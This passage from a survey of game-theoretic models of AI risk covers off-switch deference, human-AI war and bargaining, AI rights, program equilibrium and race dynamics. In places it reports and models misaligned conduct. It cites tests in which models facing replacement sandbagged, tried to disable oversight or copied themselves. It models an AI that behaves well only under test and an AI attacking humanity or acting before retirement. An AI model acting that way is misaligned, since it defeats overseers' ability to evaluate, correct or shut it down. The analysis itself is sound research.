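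Nayebi also proves that deferring and doing good are logically independent. An AI that always defers can still leave the human worse off if she approves harmful actions. To guarantee that the human benefits on average, Nayebi has to assume that shutting down is safe on average and that the human refuses any action that her information suggests would be worse than shutting down.

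## Games between humans and an AI with its own goals

The robot in the off-switch game wants whatever the human wants, and can only be mistaken about what that is. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) instead model an AI with goals that people don't share. It can plan ahead and predict what people will do. People can't reliably control it, but attacking them would put it at serious risk. Salib and Goldstein choose this middle range of power because weaker systems pose little threat and no law could restrain much stronger ones.

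### Why conflict might be the default

The two players are humans and AIs, and each either attacks the other or ignores it. A human attack means shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. An AI attack means anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their goals. The payoffs, with humans first, are:

| | AIs ignore | AIs attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans ignore** | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
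| **Humans attack** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

Salib and Goldstein argue that current law, which treats an AI as its developer's property, puts humans and an AI with its own goals in a prisoner's dilemma. The AI uses computing power that a more obedient replacement could put to better use, so the developer has reason to switch it off, and the police and courts would take the developer's side. An AI that foresees this has reason to strike first, and hard enough that nobody can strike back.

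Salib and Goldstein write that only the relative sizes of the payoffs matter, not the exact numbers. The result depends mostly on how much an attack destroys. Peace is worth 6,000 in total, and a one-sided attack leaves 5,000, all of it for the attacker, so the attack destroys only a sixth of the total. If it destroyed more than half, the attacker would get less than the 3,000 it could have had from peace, and the game would be a coordination game with a peaceful equilibrium under existing law. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the default could be a coordination game or Chicken, and they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. That difficulty makes it a good test for a remedy, but it isn't evidence that conflict is the default.

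Threatening to punish the AI would not help, because it already expects the worst, but a legal right not to be deleted might. Suppose this right leads humans to exploit the AI rather than destroy it, which leaves 3,500 for them and 1,500 for the AI. The AI obeys because fighting back would bring it only 1,000, and humans prefer 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But the AI needs more than 1,000 and humans need more than 3,000, so the arrangement works only if there is more than 4,000 to divide. The AI also has reason to doubt that the right would last, because everything it gains from the right comes at human expense.

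### Trade as a way out

Salib and Goldstein propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because a successful attack would leave no court to hear the case, but a court could enforce a contract to swap a vaccine formula for computing time. Each such exchange also makes both sides better off, unlike a right not to be deleted.

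In the example, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, and the exchanges continue until one side attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could get from a surprise attack. Mutual trade is then an equilibrium, and so is mutual attack, which makes this a coordination game.

The calculation leaves out discounting, which allows for players caring less about later gains or expecting trade to end for some other reason. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges are needed. But discounting limits what trade can be worth, however many exchanges there are. If each exchange leads to another with probability δ, the expected total is 3/(1 − δ), which is above 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With δ at 0.999, trade is worth 3,000, which is too little to justify giving up an attack. For trade to be worth enough, the chance that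 it will end within a year can be almost 20 per cent if the two sides trade every day, but only about 0.7 per cent if they trade once a month.

Another problem is that the three-round example in their appendix works only because an attacker loses everything it has earned from trade. Each round of trade earns 4, and a one-sided attack gives the attacker 10 in total, whenever it happens. Three rounds of trade earn 12, so trading in every round is better. But if a player that attacked in the last round could keep the 8 it had already earned, it would finish with 18, and by backward induction both sides would attack in the first round. Elsewhere, Salib and Goldstein say that cooperation requires a game with no known last round.

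They also say that risk dominance favours trade. If trade is worth V in total, a player should trade when it thinks the probability that the other will trade is above 1,000/(V − 4,000). This threshold is nearly 100 per cent at 1,667 exchanges, 50 per cent at 2,000 exchanges, where V is 6,000, and 17 per cent when V is 10,000. A wary player would therefore risk trading only if trade were worth much more than an attack.

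Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, while AIs are still too weak to threaten anyone. By giving up the chance to exploit these systems, humans would send a costly signal that they intend to trade. This addresses the right problem, although people's behavior while they feel safe is weak evidence of how they would act when frightened.

### The bargaining range

The players in the table above can't negotiate. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein lets them, using a theory from political science. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why rational states ever fight, given that war destroys part of what they are fighting over. They could avoid the destruction by agreeing on a division that reflects their chances of winning.

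Suppose humans and an AI are in dispute over resources worth 1. The AI would win a war with probability p, and war would destroy a fraction d of the resources. The AI then expects p(1 − d) from war, and humans expect (1 − p)(1 − d). Both prefer peace if the AI's share lies between

p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

This is the *bargaining range*, and its width is always d. (Goldstein's paper misprints the upper limit, but the error doesn't affect the argument.) If the AI has a 30 per cent chance of winning and war destroys a fifth of the resources, any share for the AI between 0.24 and 0.44 is better for both sides than fighting. Conflicting goals are therefore not enough to explain a war. Something must also stop the two sides from reaching a deal or keeping it.

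One obstacle is private information. Suppose humans don't know whether the AI is weak, with a 20 per cent chance of winning, or strong, with a 60 per cent chance. With d still at 0.2, a weak AI would accept a share of 0.16 and a strong one would insist on 0.48. Offering 0.48 guarantees peace and leaves humans with 0.52. Offering 0.16 leaves them with 0.84 if the AI is weak, but leads to a war worth 0.32 to them if it is strong. The low offer is better on average if they think the AI is more than about 38 per cent likely to be weak. Rational humans may therefore risk war. A strong AI can't remove this risk by announcing that it is strong, because a weak AI would say the same to get a better offer.

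Goldstein expects this problem to be unusually bad with AI. Nobody knows how to estimate an AI's chance of winning a war from its test scores, and there has been no earlier war with an AI to learn from. People may also refuse to believe that an AI can be bargained with. If they were certain of victory, they would insist on keeping at least 0.8, and an AI with a better than 25 per cent chance of winning would rather fight. His remedies include better measurement of capabilities and more research into how AI systems work internally.

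But more information doesn't always bring peace. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming more confident about what Hitler wanted, because it decided it was unwilling to give him that. Research into an AI's goals could lead humans to a similar conclusion about the AI. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke, 1999) adds that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads. On that view, the model can explain what makes war possible but can't predict when one will happen.

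### A shift of power over two periods

The other obstacle is that a side may be able to break its promise. Suppose there are two periods, each with a prize of 1. The AI's chance of winning a conflict is 0.2 in the first period and 0.9 in the second. Conflict lowers each side's payoff by 0.1 per period, and a conflict in the first period decides who gets both prizes.

1. If humans fight at once, they expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 per period, or 1.4 in total.
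2. If they keep the peace, the most they can get in the first period is the whole prize, 1.
3. In the second period, the AI could get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 by fighting, so it won't accept less. That leaves humans with at most 0.2.
4. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2 to humans, and they fight.

This leaves both sides worse off. The AI expects only 0.2 from an early conflict, so it would be willing to promise humans 1.5 of the total prize of 2 and keep 0.5. But humans can foresee that the AI would break this promise in the second period, when it could get 0.8 by fighting.

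If conflict costs each side 0.3 per period instead, fighting at once is worth 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 to humans. The AI would accept 0.6 in the second period, so peace is worth up to 1.4 to humans. Peace is possible whenever the cost is at least one sixth. A smaller shift of power also makes peace possible at the original cost of 0.1, as long as the AI's chance of winning rises no higher than 0.7. This supports Goldstein's proposal to cap increases in AI capabilities. Powell traces preventive wars, first strikes and fights over strategic territory to the same cause, a large and rapid shift of power.

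The result depends heavily on the assumption, which Goldstein also makes, that an early conflict settles both periods. But winning a war against one AI would not erase the knowledge of how to build another. If humans had to face a new AI in the second period, as strong as the old one would have been, fighting at once would bring them at most 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9, and they would do better to keep the peace. A preventive war therefore makes sense only if humans follow victory with a lasting ban on building such AIs.

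Some bargains themselves change the balance of power. An AI that accepts an off switch, for example, becomes weaker in every later negotiation. Goldstein therefore expects compromise to be unusually hard over off switches and over an AI's right to improve itself.

Salib and Goldstein believe that rights to trade avoid the problem of shifting power because both sides gain from them. The two-period example supports a weaker claim, that trade can avoid the problem only if the gains to humans are big enough. If peaceful trade adds s to the total in each period and humans receive all of it, peace is worth up to 1.2 + 2s to them. Peace can therefore match fighting once s reaches 0.1, a tenth of the prize. If trade adds less than that, or humans receive only part of a gain that size, they are better off fighting.

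A binding promise would be another way out. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) suggests that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans can't, and use them in bargaining with each other. If an AI could bind itself to leave humans 0.5 in the second period, peace would be worth up to 1.5 to the humans, but they would still need some way to check that the commitment was real.

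Goldstein's third concern is how far a war would go once it began. He models this as a coordination game in which limited war is worth 0.4 to each side and total war 0.1. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do so. Human armies have often coordinated on conspicuous limits, such as a coast or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. An AI may have no territory and no civilians, so Goldstein suggests giving AIs a state of their own, perhaps in Antarctica.

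### Humanity as a single player

Salib and Goldstein's own account of the danger depends on humans having divided interests. A company that shuts down an AI gets the benefit, while everyone is exposed to the retaliation. Under the rights they propose, people in general would gain from trading with AIs, but the company that paid to build an AI would lose control of the AI's work. A table with one payoff for all humans can't show why that company might resist those rights.

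Powell describes how factions within a state can cause a war that the state would have avoided if it had acted as a single player. Factions can also damage trade. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which confiscated merchants' property and used the money to find more victims, although this drove away foreign traders and hurt the country. They use the example to show why AIs would need protection from extortion, but it is also a reason to doubt that a government would protect trade just because the country as a whole gains from it.

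Humanity is also divided into states. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's two explanations for war to governments and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them builds superintelligence. A government that feared a rival in this way might side with an AI against other people, a possibility that a two-player game between humanity and an AI leaves out.

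### One AI with fixed aims

Salib and Goldstein write that treating AIs as one player "may not be a simplification at all", because copies with identical goals could act together and the first AGI might crowd out investment in others. But it is uncertain what counts as one AI, and copies may not share goals. Suppose there are ten AIs, each with a one in 10,000 chance of attacking in any round, and any attack ends trade for all of them. Trade then survives a round with probability 0.999, which is below the 0.9994 that cooperation requires, so even a reliable AI would do better to attack at the start.

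Thousands of rounds of trade also require an AI whose goals stay the same. Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which versions of Claude and GPT-4 learned that systems with different goals would replace them. Some responded by making deliberate mistakes, trying to disable oversight or trying to copy themselves to another server. These tests show that a model may protect a goal during a task, but not that it would keep that goal through years of trading or after its owner retrained it.

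### Aims that trade can satisfy

Trade can keep the peace only if humans have something the AI wants and can't get more easily by force. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible. Even if it were better than people at everything, including maintaining its own computers, it might still hire people to maintain them so that it could spend its computing power on finding primes.

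Whether an AI does better to trade with people or to take their resources depends on what it is short of. People don't need AI chips to live, so an AI that is short of chips can gain by paying them in other goods for their work. But people do need energy, so an AI that is short of energy, and can do their work with less of it, would do better to take the power supply and let them starve. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails in that case.

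The outcome depends on how much the AI wants, as well as what it wants. In the two-period example, suppose the AI wants a tenth of the prize in each period and has no use for more. Humans can give it that and keep 1.8 in total, more than the 1.4 they would get by fighting. The AI's growing power is then harmless. Peaceful coexistence with the prime-finding AI is much harder, because there are infinitely many primes and it can always use more resources.

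Some aims might be impossible to divide, such as sole control of the world's computers. Fearon doubts that indivisible issues explain many wars, since the two sides could take turns or draw lots. A lottery that gave the AI the same chance of success as a war would spare both sides the damage. Powell replies that the loser might refuse to accept the result, which makes this another case of a promise that can't be enforced.

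### Courts and a stronger party

Courts matter less for small trades than Salib and Goldstein's tables suggest. Without a court, a side that takes the goods and doesn't pay gets 5 instead of 3. If its partner then stops cooperating, both get 1 in every later round. Cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least 50 per cent, so two regular partners can trade without law. Salib and Goldstein agree that informal enforcement works in close-knit groups, but argue that a large economy of strangers needs formal rules.

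A court can't stop the stronger side from attacking, so the rights last only as long as both sides gain more from trade than from war. Salib and Goldstein point out that non-citizens can't vote in many elections and that foreign companies operating abroad have no right to free speech. Yet few governments tax either group so heavily that its property rights become worthless, because trade would suffer. The comparison is fair while governments are the stronger party, but it is less reassuring about an AI that no longer needs human courts to protect its property.

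Salib and Goldstein's safeguards are legal duties for AIs, including a ban on improving themselves without human oversight and a requirement to disclose how they use computing power. The penalty for a violation would depend on how much it helped the AI gain power. These duties would have to work early, because an AI that had already become too strong could ignore the penalty.

Another of their suggestions, which doesn't rely on courts, is for humans to prepare a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked. Losing that production would hurt the AI far more than it would hurt humans. In the two-period example, suppose this raises the AI's cost of conflict to 0.4 per period while the human cost stays at 0.1. The AI would then accept 0.5 in the second period, and peace would be worth up to 1.5 to humans, compared with 1.4 for fighting. The system would have to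 survive the AI's attempts to disable it.

### An AI that gains from waiting

The prisoner's dilemma has no separate time periods, so the AI in it can't wait for a better time to fight. In the two-period example, the AI gets 0.2 by fighting at once and at least 0.8 by waiting for the second period. Humans, rather than the AI, have a reason to start a war, and the AI would strike early only if it expected them to attack. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that Fearon's and Powell's models both predict that rising states will keep the peace while they grow. Monteiro and Debs also name exceptions, including Germany and Japan in the Second World War.

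This weakens Salib and Goldstein's reply to the most obvious objection, that property and contracts would help an AI gather the means to defeat humanity. They answer that conflict is practically certain without rights, so at worst the rights delay it. But if an AI would have waited anyway, the rights may only make it stronger. Suppose the rights raise the AI's chance of winning in the second period from 0.6 to 0.9. The most that peace could be worth to humans then falls from 1.5 to 1.2, so the rights would cause the war they were meant to prevent, unless trade made up the difference.

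An AI that expects its owner to replace it is in the opposite position. If its successor will have different goals, it loses any chance of achieving its own once it is retired, so it has a strong reason to act before then. Whether the AI is a rising or declining power therefore depends on whether each AI model regards its successor as a continuation of itself.

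## AI systems that can read, copy or simulate each other

In the games so far, each player chooses independently and cannot see another player's reasoning. These assumptions suit governments, but both can fail for software. Two governments might delegate their decisions in the race to copies of the same AI system, whose choices would tend to match. Each might also let the other read its system's code, or run the code in advance to see what it does.

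### Playing against a copy

In the low-cost race, accelerating is a dominant strategy, and both countries get 5 instead of 6. Suppose an AI system chooses for each country, and the two systems are so alike that whichever path one takes, the other takes the same path with probability m. The expected payoffs are then:

- **Holding back:** 6m + 3(1 − m) = 3 + 3m
- **Accelerating:** 5m + 7(1 − m) = 7 − 2m

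Holding back is better once m is above 0.8. At 0.9, for example, it is worth 5.7 and accelerating is worth 5.2.

This calculation treats a system's own choice as evidence about what the other will choose, as *evidential decision theory* recommends. *Causal decision theory* counts only what a choice causes. The two systems run separately, so neither can change what the other does, and accelerating is dominant on the causal view even if m is 1.

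Defenders of the evidential view point out that copies that reason evidentially get 6 each, while copies that reason causally get 5. Causal theorists reply that the evidential copies were each lucky to have a partner that held back, and that either would have got 7 by accelerating. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, trace the dispute to Newcomb's problem, in which someone must choose after a reliable predictor has already acted on its forecast of the choice. The payoff table can't settle the dispute, because both sides accept its numbers and the value of m but disagree about which probabilities to multiply the payoffs by.

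Frequent agreement between two systems can lead us to overestimate m. Two unrelated systems that each hold back 95 per cent of the time will match in about 90 per cent of games. But if one of them accelerates, the other is still 95 per cent likely to hold back, so accelerating is worth 6.9 and holding back 5.85. The evidential argument therefore requires that when one system departs from its usual choice, the other tends to do so too.

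*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) builds a model on that idea. The players share a plan, and the model includes the probability that if one player abandons it, the other will too. With the low-cost payoffs, mutual restraint is an equilibrium in the paper's sense once that probability reaches 0.5, and mutual acceleration is no longer an equilibrium once it exceeds two thirds. These thresholds are lower than 0.8 because a player that keeps to the plan can be certain that the other will too.

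The disagreement between the two theories disappears if one designer chooses a single policy for both copies. If the policy is to hold back with probability r, and each copy randomises separately, each country's expected payoff is 5 + r². This is highest when r = 1, so the best policy is to hold back every time. A causal theorist can agree, because the designer's choice causes both actions.

Treating the copies as one player assumes that nobody can change one without changing the other. If two governments can each secretly retrain their own copy, they are two players again, in the original race. Giving the copies different instructions could also make them separate players. Kundu and colleagues note that two language-model agents are exact copies only if they share the same underlying model, instructions and surrounding software.

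### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, found a route to cooperation that doesn't depend on either theory of choice. Each player submits a program to play for it, and each program can read the other's text before it picks a move. A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs from which no player gains by replacing only its own. In the low-cost race, both governments could submit this one:

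> If the other program is identical to this one, hold back. Otherwise, accelerate.

Both programs then hold back, and each government gets 6. If a government submits any other program, its rival accelerates, so it gets at most 5. Accelerating was dominant in the original race because it didn't affect the rival's choice, but here submitting a more aggressive program changes what the rival's program does.

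Two programs that always accelerate are also in equilibrium, so readable code makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Tennenholtz proves that programs can support any outcome that independent choices can produce, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others can force on it. That minimum is 5 in the low-cost race. In one such outcome, Country 1 always holds back and Country 2 accelerates a third of the time, which gives them 5 and about 6.3. The governments would still have to bargain over which programs to submit.

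The identity test is also very brittle. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that both programs defect if one contains an extra comment, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. To cooperate using this test, two governments with separate engineering teams would have to agree on every character of their code.

### Cooperation by proof

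Critch fixes this with a program called FairBot, which responds to what the other program does rather than how its text is written. FairBot searches every proof up to a certain length for one showing that the other program will hold back against it. If it finds one, it holds back. Otherwise it accelerates. As long as its proofs are sound, it never holds back against a program that accelerates.

When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other to go first, so one might expect both searches to fail. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen tackle the question got it wrong at first. In fact, both programs hold back if they can search for long enough proofs. The reason is a version of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, outline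 the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Take a sentence S that refers to itself: "If S has a proof, both programs will hold back." Logicians know how to construct such sentences.
2. Suppose S has a proof. The programs can check that proof, which establishes both what S says and that S has a proof. Together, these prove that both programs will hold back.
3. Each program holds back when it finds such a proof. So if S has a proof, both programs will hold back.
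4. That is exactly what S says, so the first three steps have proved S.
5. Since S has a proof, there is also a proof that both programs will hold back. They find it, and they do.

Critch showed that this still works when the programs can search only for proofs of limited length, which is true of any real program.

A more trusting program might hold back unless it finds a proof that the other will accelerate. Critch and colleagues show that the same logic leads two such programs, given enough time to search, to both accelerate, because the prediction that they will accelerate is self-fulfilling. They suggest that institutions about to let each other see how they make decisions should first adopt the less trusting rule, cooperating only if they find a proof that the other will cooperate.

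Searching every possible proof takes too long to be practical, though Critch and colleagues expect better search methods to help. The programs could also try the known proof of cooperation first. A harder problem is that the other player may be a large neural network, and Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) warn in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that proving anything about what such a network will do may be difficult or impossible.

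### Cooperation by simulation

Running a program is often easier than proving something about it. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, say 5 per cent. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move.

When two of these programs meet, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on. Each level has a 5 per cent chance of holding back without a further simulation, so the chain ends after 19 simulations on average. The last program holds back, and so does every program above it, because each copies the one it simulates. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move.

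A program that always accelerates can exploit the unconditional 5 per cent, but in the low-cost race it gets only 0.05 × 7 + 0.95 × 5 = 5.1, compared with 6 for a program that holds back. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) proves that proof-based and simulation-based programs also cooperate with each other in the prisoner's dilemma, so the two governments need not choose the same method.

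With three players, the method may never finish, because each program has to simulate two others and every simulation starts 1.9 more on average. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. The list determines how many levels of simulation there will be, and each level passes on a shorter list, so every chain of simulations ends. They prove that this recovers nearly everything in Tennenholtz's theorem. Without shared random numbers, no simulation-based method can recover all of it.

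### A single number for similarity

Governments are unlikely to publish their systems' full code. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues show that players can cooperate with much less information. In their model, each player submits a policy, and each policy receives only a noisy measure of how different the policies are.

Suppose each country in the low-cost race has a policy of holding back if the reported difference between the two policies is no higher than a threshold. The reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both countries always hold back. If Country 1 lowers its threshold to 0.75, the gap rises to 0.25, so Country 1 holds back half the time and Country 2 three quarters of the time. Country 1's payoff then falls from 6 to about 5.9. No other threshold would give it more than 6, so mutual restraint is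 an equilibrium.

This argument doesn't require evidential reasoning, because Country 1's designers cause the reported difference to rise when they change their policy, and Country 2's policy responds to that rise. But the measure has to track the differences that matter. If the reported number stayed the same whatever the designers did, the original race would be unchanged.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove that a single number for how different the players are can support the same cooperative outcomes as full transparency, if difference is measured the right way. Under further conditions, including that the measure is lowest for exact copies, the best equilibrium in a symmetric game gives both players the same payoff. Similarity could then rule out unequal deals like the one Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

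Finding these equilibria is harder than proving that they exist. Pairs of neural networks trained against each other on a more complex prisoner's dilemma generally ended in mutual defection. When the networks were first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents, they reached partial cooperation in 26 of 28 runs.

### Paying to simulate the other player

A model can also let only one player simulate the other and make that player pay to do so. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example in which Alice is deciding whether to let an AI from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 savings. If the AI cooperates, she and Bobble gain $25,000 each. If it cheats, she loses her savings and Bobble gets $150,000. Without simulation, Alice expects the AI to cheat, so she declines.

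Bobble then shares enough code for Alice to simulate the AI and find out what it will do, at a cost to her of $7,000 per simulation. In the new equilibrium, Alice simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts the AI blindly, while Bobble makes it cheat 7 per cent of the time. Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble $25,000. If the cost of simulation fell to $1,000, Alice would still simulate five times in six, because that rate leaves Bobble indifferent between honesty and cheating, but Bobble would make the AI cheat only 1 per cent of the time.

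The ability to simulate can also leave both sides worse off. In another of their examples, two people could start a business worth 100 to each of them. One would protect the profits with a four-letter password. The other would never try to guess it, because a wrong guess means prison. But if the second person can easily simulate the first one's choice of password, they can steal the money. The first person foresees this and refuses to start the business, so both get nothing.

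Simulation can even hurt only the player who uses it. Suppose Ann chooses up or down and Ben chooses left or right, with these payoffs, Ann's first:

| | Ben: left | Ben: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Ann: down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left is better for Ben whatever Ann does, so she chooses down and gets 2. If Ben knows that she will simulate him and respond to what she sees, he can choose right instead. Her best response is then up, which lowers her payoff to 1 and raises his from 1 to 2. Simulation lets Ben commit to a move, as if he had moved first.

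In the low-cost race, one-way simulation changes nothing, because the country that simulates does best by accelerating no matter what it learns. The programs described earlier avoid this problem because their authors commit them in advance to reward restraint. In the high-cost race, Country 2 would hold back if it knew that Country 1 would simulate it and respond. But mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium, since a government certain that its rival will accelerate has nothing to learn from a simulation. According to Kovařík and colleagues' results, someone would have to pay Country 1 to simulate to remove this bad equilibrium.

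### An agent that can't tell a test from reality

Alice's simulation is useful only if Bobble's AI can't recognise it as a test and behave well only while being tested. A modeller can represent an AI that can't tell the test from the real situation by putting both in one information set. The AI may pass through both, so it can reach the same information set twice without knowing it has been there before.

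Most game theory assumes *perfect recall*, meaning that players never forget what they knew or did. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020) uses the term *absent-mindedness* for players who forget even how many moves they have made. The standard example is the absent-minded driver, which Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997. To get home, a driver must take the second exit from a motorway. The payoff is 4 for taking that exit, 0 for taking the first and 1 for missing both. The exits look the same, and the driver can't remember whether one has already gone by.

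Always exiting gives a payoff of 0, and always continuing gives 1. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p², which is highest, at about 1.33, when p is two thirds. The absent-minded driver therefore does better by randomising, which someone with perfect recall who faces only chance never needs to do.

The driver also faces a version of the two-copies problem. Suppose the plan is always to continue. On reaching an exit, the driver thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving seems to be worth 2, compared with 1 for continuing. But a driver who reasoned this way would leave at the first exit and get 0. The calculation changes the choice at one exit while holding the other fixed, although the same policy governs both.

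Alice's test has the same structure. Suppose she tests the AI once and hires it only if it cooperates, and the AI can't tell the test from the real job. If it cooperates with probability p each time, Bobble's expected payoff in thousands of dollars is

p × (25p + 150(1 − p)).

Bobble does best by setting p to 0.6. The AI then passes the test 60 per cent of the time and, once hired, steals the money 40 per cent of the time. Alice loses $15,000 on average, before paying for the test. If she required the AI to pass five separate tests, Bobble would do best to make it cooperate every time. Kovařík and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a simulation also reveals the result of any random choice the AI will make.

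It may be impossible to build tests that an AI can't distinguish from reality. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) takes seriously the objection that a capable agent could always expose a simulation by running some randomly chosen experiment, but argues that indistinguishable simulations should be possible under certain conditions. They seem most plausible for narrow tasks where the tester controls everything the AI sees. A months-long AI research project would be much harder to fake.

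Forgetting is a more natural assumption for software than for people, because designers can decide what a system remembers. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) gives the example of a driving assistant that has to judge a human driver's skill but is not allowed to store information about that person.

### Language models that submit programs

Language models can now write and read the programs that this theory requires. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked models to read 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predict whether each would always cooperate with a cooperative partner. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and still 84 per cent when meaningless strings replaced every name in the code. Models have become much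 better at programming since then, so understanding short programs is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

The researchers then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. After each match, the agents could read their opponent's last program and write a new one. Agents instructed to deceive did not do much better than their opponents, and cooperative agents lost only moderately to them. When the researchers simulated evolution among the agents in the prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. In a more complex game about collecting coins, agents that maximised their own score took over.

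These results are weak evidence for program equilibrium because each match lasted ten rounds, so a program could cooperate by responding to its opponent's earlier moves without reading its code. The agents' programs did increasingly rely on past moves. They inspected their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards, and in the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler, often resembling tit for tat. A one-round game would test Tennenholtz's idea better.

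Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, had o4-mini read one player's program and write the best response to it. This method quickly found the best outcome in three simple coordination games but gave unstable results in a harder food-gathering task. Both players received the same payoff in the coordination games, so neither had a reason to cheat. The experiment therefore tests whether models can coordinate through code, but not whether code can make rivals trust each other.

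Similarity scores are easier to provide than readable code, but current models don't use them reliably. Kundu and colleagues told nine models how similar they were to their opponent in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Six always defected at 0 per cent similarity and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, usually on the grounds that its choice could not affect its opponent's. Models from Google and Anthropic also cooperated when the score came from comparing random coin tosses, which have no bearing on how an opponent will play. A rival could exploit such a model by inventing a high score.

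Current systems fall furthest short of the theory in how much they reveal about themselves. A large model's weights are technically its program, but another system can't read them the way it would read a page of Python, and companies often keep them secret. Governments in a race could instead let short, readable programs make the final choice, as in these experiments. Each government would still need inspectors to check that its rival was really using the program it had shown, because, as Kovařík and colleagues warn, a player could hand over fake code or change the code after sharing it.

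## How players are assumed to choose, and how people and language models do choose

Governments, companies and language models are less predictable than a short program, which follows its rule exactly. As well as the players, payoffs, moves and information, a modeller therefore has to specify a choice rule, which is an assumption about how the players decide. Changing the choice rule can reverse a prediction even when the payoff table stays the same.

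### One race under three choice rules

Nash equilibrium assumes that each country makes its best reply without error. *Noisy choice* assumes only that a country is more likely to pick an option the better it is. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, give the usual formula, which has the same form as the one for the mistaken human in the off-switch game. If holding back is worth Δ more than accelerating, a country holds back with probability

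1/(1 + exp(−λΔ)).

The country chooses at random when λ is 0, and comes closer to always making the best reply as λ grows. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, each country replies in this noisy way to the other's actual mix of choices. For the two-country race, Δ is cq − 2, where c is the cost of acceleration and q is the probability that the rival holds back.

Suppose λ is 1, so that a country picks the better of two options about 73 per cent of the time when it is better by 1. Each country holds back 13 per cent of the time in the low-cost race and 20 per cent in the high-cost race. The difference between a prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game almost disappears, because a country that needs to be two-thirds sure its rival will hold back can't be that sure of a rival that often makes mistakes. The high-cost race has an equilibrium in which both countries usually hold back only if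 λ is above about 3.1. At that level, a country picks the worse option about 4 per cent of the time when the other is better by 1.

In models of *imitation*, players copy each other instead of calculating. Members of a population play against each other and sometimes compare results. The better a strategy has done, the more likely others are to copy it, and players occasionally try a strategy at random. *Evolutionary game theory* works out which strategies the population uses in the long run. A large population in which random experiments are rare tends to settle on the risk-dominant choice, which in this race is to accelerate whenever the cost is below 4.

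| Cost of acceleration | Nash equilibrium | Noisy choice (λ = 1) | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both accelerate | each holds back 13% of the time | most accelerate |
| 3 | both hold back, or both accelerate | each holds back 20% of the time | most accelerate |
| 5 | both hold back, or both accelerate | each holds back 94% of the time | most hold back |

Noisy choice also makes the scale of the payoffs matter. Multiplying every payoff by ten leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged, but under noisy choice it has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten, which would bring back the restrained equilibrium of the high-cost race. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues avoid this dependence on scale by rescaling every game so that its payoffs span a range of one.

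### A race among imitators

In *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, a 2019 research agenda, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts objected that the model of Armstrong and colleagues leaves out how teams adapt their strategies over time. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled this adaptation in a population of 100 virtual developers that race in pairs. In each round, a developer works either safely, which costs more, or unsafely, which is s times as fast. A developer that always works unsafely has a probability r of a setback that destroys everything it has earned.

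If the finish is near, the prize for winning outweighs all other earnings. An unsafe developer always beats a safe one, and equal rivals split the prize. Payoffs are averages per round, so finishing sooner is also worth something. Setting the payoff of two safe developers at 1, the formulas reduce to:

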